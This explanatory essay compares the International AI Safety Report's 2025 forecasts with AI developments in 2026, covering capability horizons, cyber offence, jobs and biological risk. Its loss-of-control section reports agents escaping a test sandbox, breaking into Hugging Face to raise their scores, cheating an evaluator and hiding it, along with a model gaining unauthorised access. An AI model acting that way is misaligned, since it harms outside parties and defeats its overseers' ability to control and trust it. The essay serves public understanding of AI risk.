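The second report's figure was lower. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Reliable completion is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time.

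The exact horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low.

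A subtler problem is that multiplying the human time by the same factor does not always make tasks harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the jump from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 was in the easier range, so it probably overstates how much the models improved. This objection does not apply to the later rise from an hour and a half to 12 hours.

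### Tasks that a computer cannot grade

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check. The people whose times METR used to measure task length lacked the background knowledge of someone already working on the project, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours of work for a new hire. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

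METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

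One likely reason is that developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Success is easy to reward when a computer can check a proof or a program, but much harder when nobody will know for months whether a research idea was good.

Epoch AI tested six recent models on its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score similarly on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own work to better work by people.

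OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, claims that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company put its agents' success rate at 46% on delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. An agent can evidently complete some tasks that would take a person days and still fail at more than half of much shorter ones.

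*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used such figures to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google found. Naam compared the companies' data with extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, and some gap is to be expected because real work is messier. But a gap this large means that a time horizon is a poor guide to the length of the jobs a company can hand over to AI.

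AI can now complete some projects that would take a person days, which most experts agreed it could not do in 2024. It is most reliable when the task is well defined and a computer can check the result. It cannot yet be left to run research projects in general.

### AI in AI research

By January 2025, developers were already using AI to write software, help design chips and select training data. The International AI Safety Report called the effect on the pace of progress "understudied".

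AI companies have since published many figures on how much AI contributes to their own work. Stan reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's production code (*Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*). According to Favaro and Clark, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021 to 2025 average. OpenAI estimated that its agents did three days of work for each day its researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

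These numbers measure activity, and progress can grow more slowly. Suppose coding takes up 57% of a project and AI makes it eight times faster. The project then goes only about twice as fast, because the other 43% takes as long as before. OpenAI made the same point about its own figures, and added that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the whole job of inventing a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither AI model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Sol's method also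 seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on descriptions of the human method and still could not match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. The experiment tested only one invention, so the percentages could be quite different for another.

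*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evaluations of AI agents as researchers use narrow tasks with checkable results, whereas much research is more open-ended. In two case studies, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure by how much. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.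 Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic, while letting METR publish its main conclusions, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it might imminently reach this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already reached it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The central estimate supports her claim, but much of the plausible range is below a doubling.

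## Which risks did it describe, and which have since appeared?

The International AI Safety Report sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories by source. Malicious use means someone uses AI to do harm. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended, such as false medical advice. Systemic risks arise when a whole society relies on AI, and they extend beyond the risks posed by any single model's capabilities. Bengio and his co-authors wrote that each category included harms that had already happened and others that might follow within a few years.

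In its key findings, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 named several harms as well established and gave examples of others for which evidence was still emerging. It also covered some risks that were on neither list.

| Category | Called established | Called emerging | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, fake intimate images, child sexual abuse material | AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks | Manipulation of public opinion |
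| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias | Loss of control | |
| Systemic risks | Privacy violations | Large-scale effects on jobs | Research divide between countries, market concentration, environmental damage, copyright infringement |

A harm counted as "established" if it had happened, whether or not it was common. Fraud with cloned voices was frequently reported, for example, but there were no reliable statistics, partly because institutions and victims often kept quiet. Privacy violations counted as established even though researchers had found no evidence that they were widespread. Experts disagreed most about the emerging risks. Some thought these were decades away, and others thought AI could harm society on a large scale within a few years.

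Many of these risks also depend on how a developer releases a model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. This helps outside researchers study it and find its flaws, but the developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies or recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Cyber offence

In 2024, AI was better at finding flaws in software than at breaking into computer systems. On problems from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. The models could read the source code on those problems, while an intruder usually has to explore an unfamiliar system without it and change plans along the way. In one set of hacking exercises, models working without guidance solved none that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

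The International AI Safety Report stated that published AI systems had not yet carried out real-world intrusions on their own. State-sponsored hackers were using AI for supporting work, such as translating technical papers and fixing errors in scripts.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents carried out such an intrusion. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a restricted environment when the agents got out, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They had inferred that it might hold material related to the test, and they took information that helped them score higher. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, after reporting it to the police. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The agents had taken thousands of actions over a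 weekend, but the immediate damage was limited.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested that model in advance, so the qualifier "published" in the 2025 finding was important.

The incident also spans more than one of the report's categories, because what the report calls a malfunction led to a cyberattack. The International AI Safety Report had treated hacking as malicious use, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

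Criminals were using AI agents too. The report had left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. According to the report, a shift towards attackers was likely only if AI automated attacks but not the matching defences, or if attackers had access to the best AI and some defenders did not. It also forecast a difficult transition, because organisations would need time to patch flaws in old software that attackers could now find more easily.

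That transition seemed to have begun by November 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

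Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements are compatible because the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses rather than new ones. AI let them work faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. The NCSC attributed this largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Open-weight release had thus contributed to the kind of misuse the report warned about.

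The NCSC did not think that AI had made established security practices obsolete. Organisations that neglected the basics were most at risk, which is close to the report's second condition, that some defenders would fall behind. Whether this will last is less clear. The agency's next post, in December, was *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

### What the report expected about loss of control

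The report defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen passively, if people hand over decisions to systems that are too fast or opaque to oversee, or trust them too much. The report concentrated on active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human oversight, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down.

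Active loss of control requires an AI system that can undermine human control and does so. Researchers had proposed ten relevant capabilities, including deception, hacking, evading oversight and developing other AI systems, but did not know which combinations would be enough to undermine human control. Tests of o1 had found rudimentary versions of several. Experts agreed that the systems of the time posed no meaningful risk of active loss of control.

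An AI system might use such capabilities because someone told it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users. One cause of misalignment is faulty feedback during training. In one study, people had too little time to check the summaries that an AI system wrote, some of which included fake quotations. The system learned from their ratings to write more convincing summaries instead of more accurate ones.

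A system can also learn the wrong behavior from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old location. A more capable system might learn to behave well only when someone is watching. There was little evidence on how likely such failures were in practice.

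Some researchers also used mathematical models to argue that a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to evade oversight, because an overseer who might interfere is an obstacle to most goals. However, some of these models falsely assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way. It is also unclear what it means for a current AI system to have a goal.

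The International AI Safety Report considered three possible speeds of AI progress. If progress was extremely rapid, the report could not rule out that AI would gain the capabilities needed for loss of control within the next several years. It considered this unlikely at the two slower speeds.

The first half of this forecast is almost impossible to refute, because "cannot rule out" is compatible with any outcome. The second half could be wrong if AI gained these capabilities while progress was only rapid, but nobody can check that because the report set no boundary between rapid progress and the faster kind. The forecast also covers only the capabilities of AI systems, not whether they would use them.

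### What the 2026 incident showed

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the Hugging Face breach in its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief drew on both companies' disclosures and an independent investigation by METR. The panel's summary page also reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. No human directed the individual steps.

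By January 2025, researchers had studied deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned system appears well behaved, mainly in artificial experiments. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, later said that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The agents of 2026 hacked, deceived and evaded oversight, all of which the report had listed as relevant capabilities.

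This was still not loss of control as the report had defined it, because people stopped the agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and a temporary failure can qualify. Observers told Booth that the incident was the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario. That claim is easier to defend under the panel's definition than under the report's.

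Separately, the panel warned that more capable agents might find more loopholes and hide their actions better, and that today's safeguards might fail once agents can understand and plan around them. It did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. But it was not reassured that people had stopped these agents, since that does not show that people could stop more capable ones. The panel even doubted that people can reliably control today's agents, which is a considerable change from the agreement among experts in January 2025.

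### Misaligned AI or careless companies?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had presented a company's failure as a technical mystery. They argued that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few enforced rules, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They thought holding companies liable would be a better response than more alignment research, and would not depend on contested claims about catastrophe. They also warned against treating the text that agents write as evidence of human-like intentions.

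Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly told Booth that sandboxes, the software enclosures in which companies test AI, are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, whereas OpenAI's test environment was connected to a service for downloading software.

The panel accepted part of this criticism in advance, calling the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to hide their cheating. Tucker and colleagues attribute this to a set-up that favoured harmful shortcuts, which is close to the faulty training feedback that Bengio and his co-writers had described as a cause of misalignment. The two sides disagree more about whether the remedy should be mainly technical or legal than about what happened.

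Two days after the panel released its brief, its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, called for frontier AI to be licensed and for its developers to be required to carry liability insurance. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he also described the dangers as "real and imminent". He was speaking for himself and went further than the brief, which contains no recommendations.

It is hard to know how common such incidents are. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening for a while. Anthropic had disclosed in April that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher. Booth noted that California and New York require companies to report a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The Hugging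 Face breach fell below that threshold, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it.

### Jobs

A study cited in the report estimated that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. This includes jobs where AI makes workers more productive as well as those it might replace. Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others did not expect sudden change. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve, how much work it could take over and how quickly businesses would adopt it.

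The early evidence on how AI affects workers was mixed. Four months after its release, ChatGPT had reduced writers' monthly earnings on one online job platform by 5.2%. But customer service agents who used AI became 14% more productive on average, and in many kinds of office work the least experienced people gained the most.

Neither result shows what happens across a whole economy. The International AI Safety Report explained that AI's effect on wages in an occupation depends largely on demand. If AI makes translation cheaper and customers order much more of it, translators can earn more. If customers order only a little more, fewer translators are needed.

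The speed of adoption was also uncertain. By some measures, general-purpose AI was spreading faster than the internet or the personal computer had. But businesses can take decades to integrate a new technology, and one study estimated that only 23% of the visual tasks that computers could take over would be cost-effective to automate.

The International AI Safety Report forecast that agents would disrupt work more than AI that needs close supervision, because they could take over whole workflows instead of single tasks. It said wages could fall suddenly within a decade if AI quickly became reliable and autonomous, while slower progress would give workers and governments more time to adapt. Agents can now complete much longer projects, but people still have to check their research, so the condition of reliable, autonomous AI for rapid disruption is only partly met.

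The more worried economists were talking about a ten-year period. Less than two years of it had passed by December 2026, so it is too early to say which group was right.

### Manipulation of public opinion

The International AI Safety Report found that in experiments, AI could be about as persuasive as people. In one study of debates, participants were as likely to agree with an AI opponent as with a human one, and AI was more persuasive when it had personal information about them.

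The report found no consensus on the effects of fake content outside experiments. Of 99 studies of fake news in one review, only eight had tried to measure its direct impact. Some researchers thought that the main obstacle for propagandists was reaching an audience, in which case better or cheaper content would make little difference.

In one experiment that fits this view, participants rated fake news written by AI as about 20% less accurate than fake news written by people, but they shared each kind about 12% of the time. Some research suggested that crudely manipulated video, made without general-purpose AI, might do as much harm as sophisticated deepfakes.

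AI-generated fakes could also do harm even if no one believes them. Once people know that AI can fabricate evidence, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". But people might learn to judge sources differently, as they did after image-editing software appeared.

The report cited some evidence that AI would become easier to use for manipulation as it improved, and might even become better at it than skilled people. That alone would not settle the dispute over whether real campaigns work, because they also have to reach people and change what they do. Few researchers had studied those later steps, so the sparse evidence did not show that such campaigns were ineffective.

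### Biological attacks

OpenAI raised its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium" with o1 in 2024, after concluding that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. It had not assessed whether o1 would help novices, who are far more numerous. The International AI Safety Report cautioned that making a weapon from a plan still takes considerable expertise, materials and laboratory work. Much of the relevant evidence is classified.

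The companies' concern soon extended to novices. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The safeguards included filters against requests for help with weapons and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

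OpenAI followed in July with its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), which treated the product as having "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could do this and described the decision as precautionary. In the second report, Bengio and colleagues noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason.

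These ratings are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face breach. They mean that companies could no longer show their models were safe without extra protection, not that anyone had used the models to make a weapon. Companies can provide some of that protection by filtering requests to models on their own servers, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.
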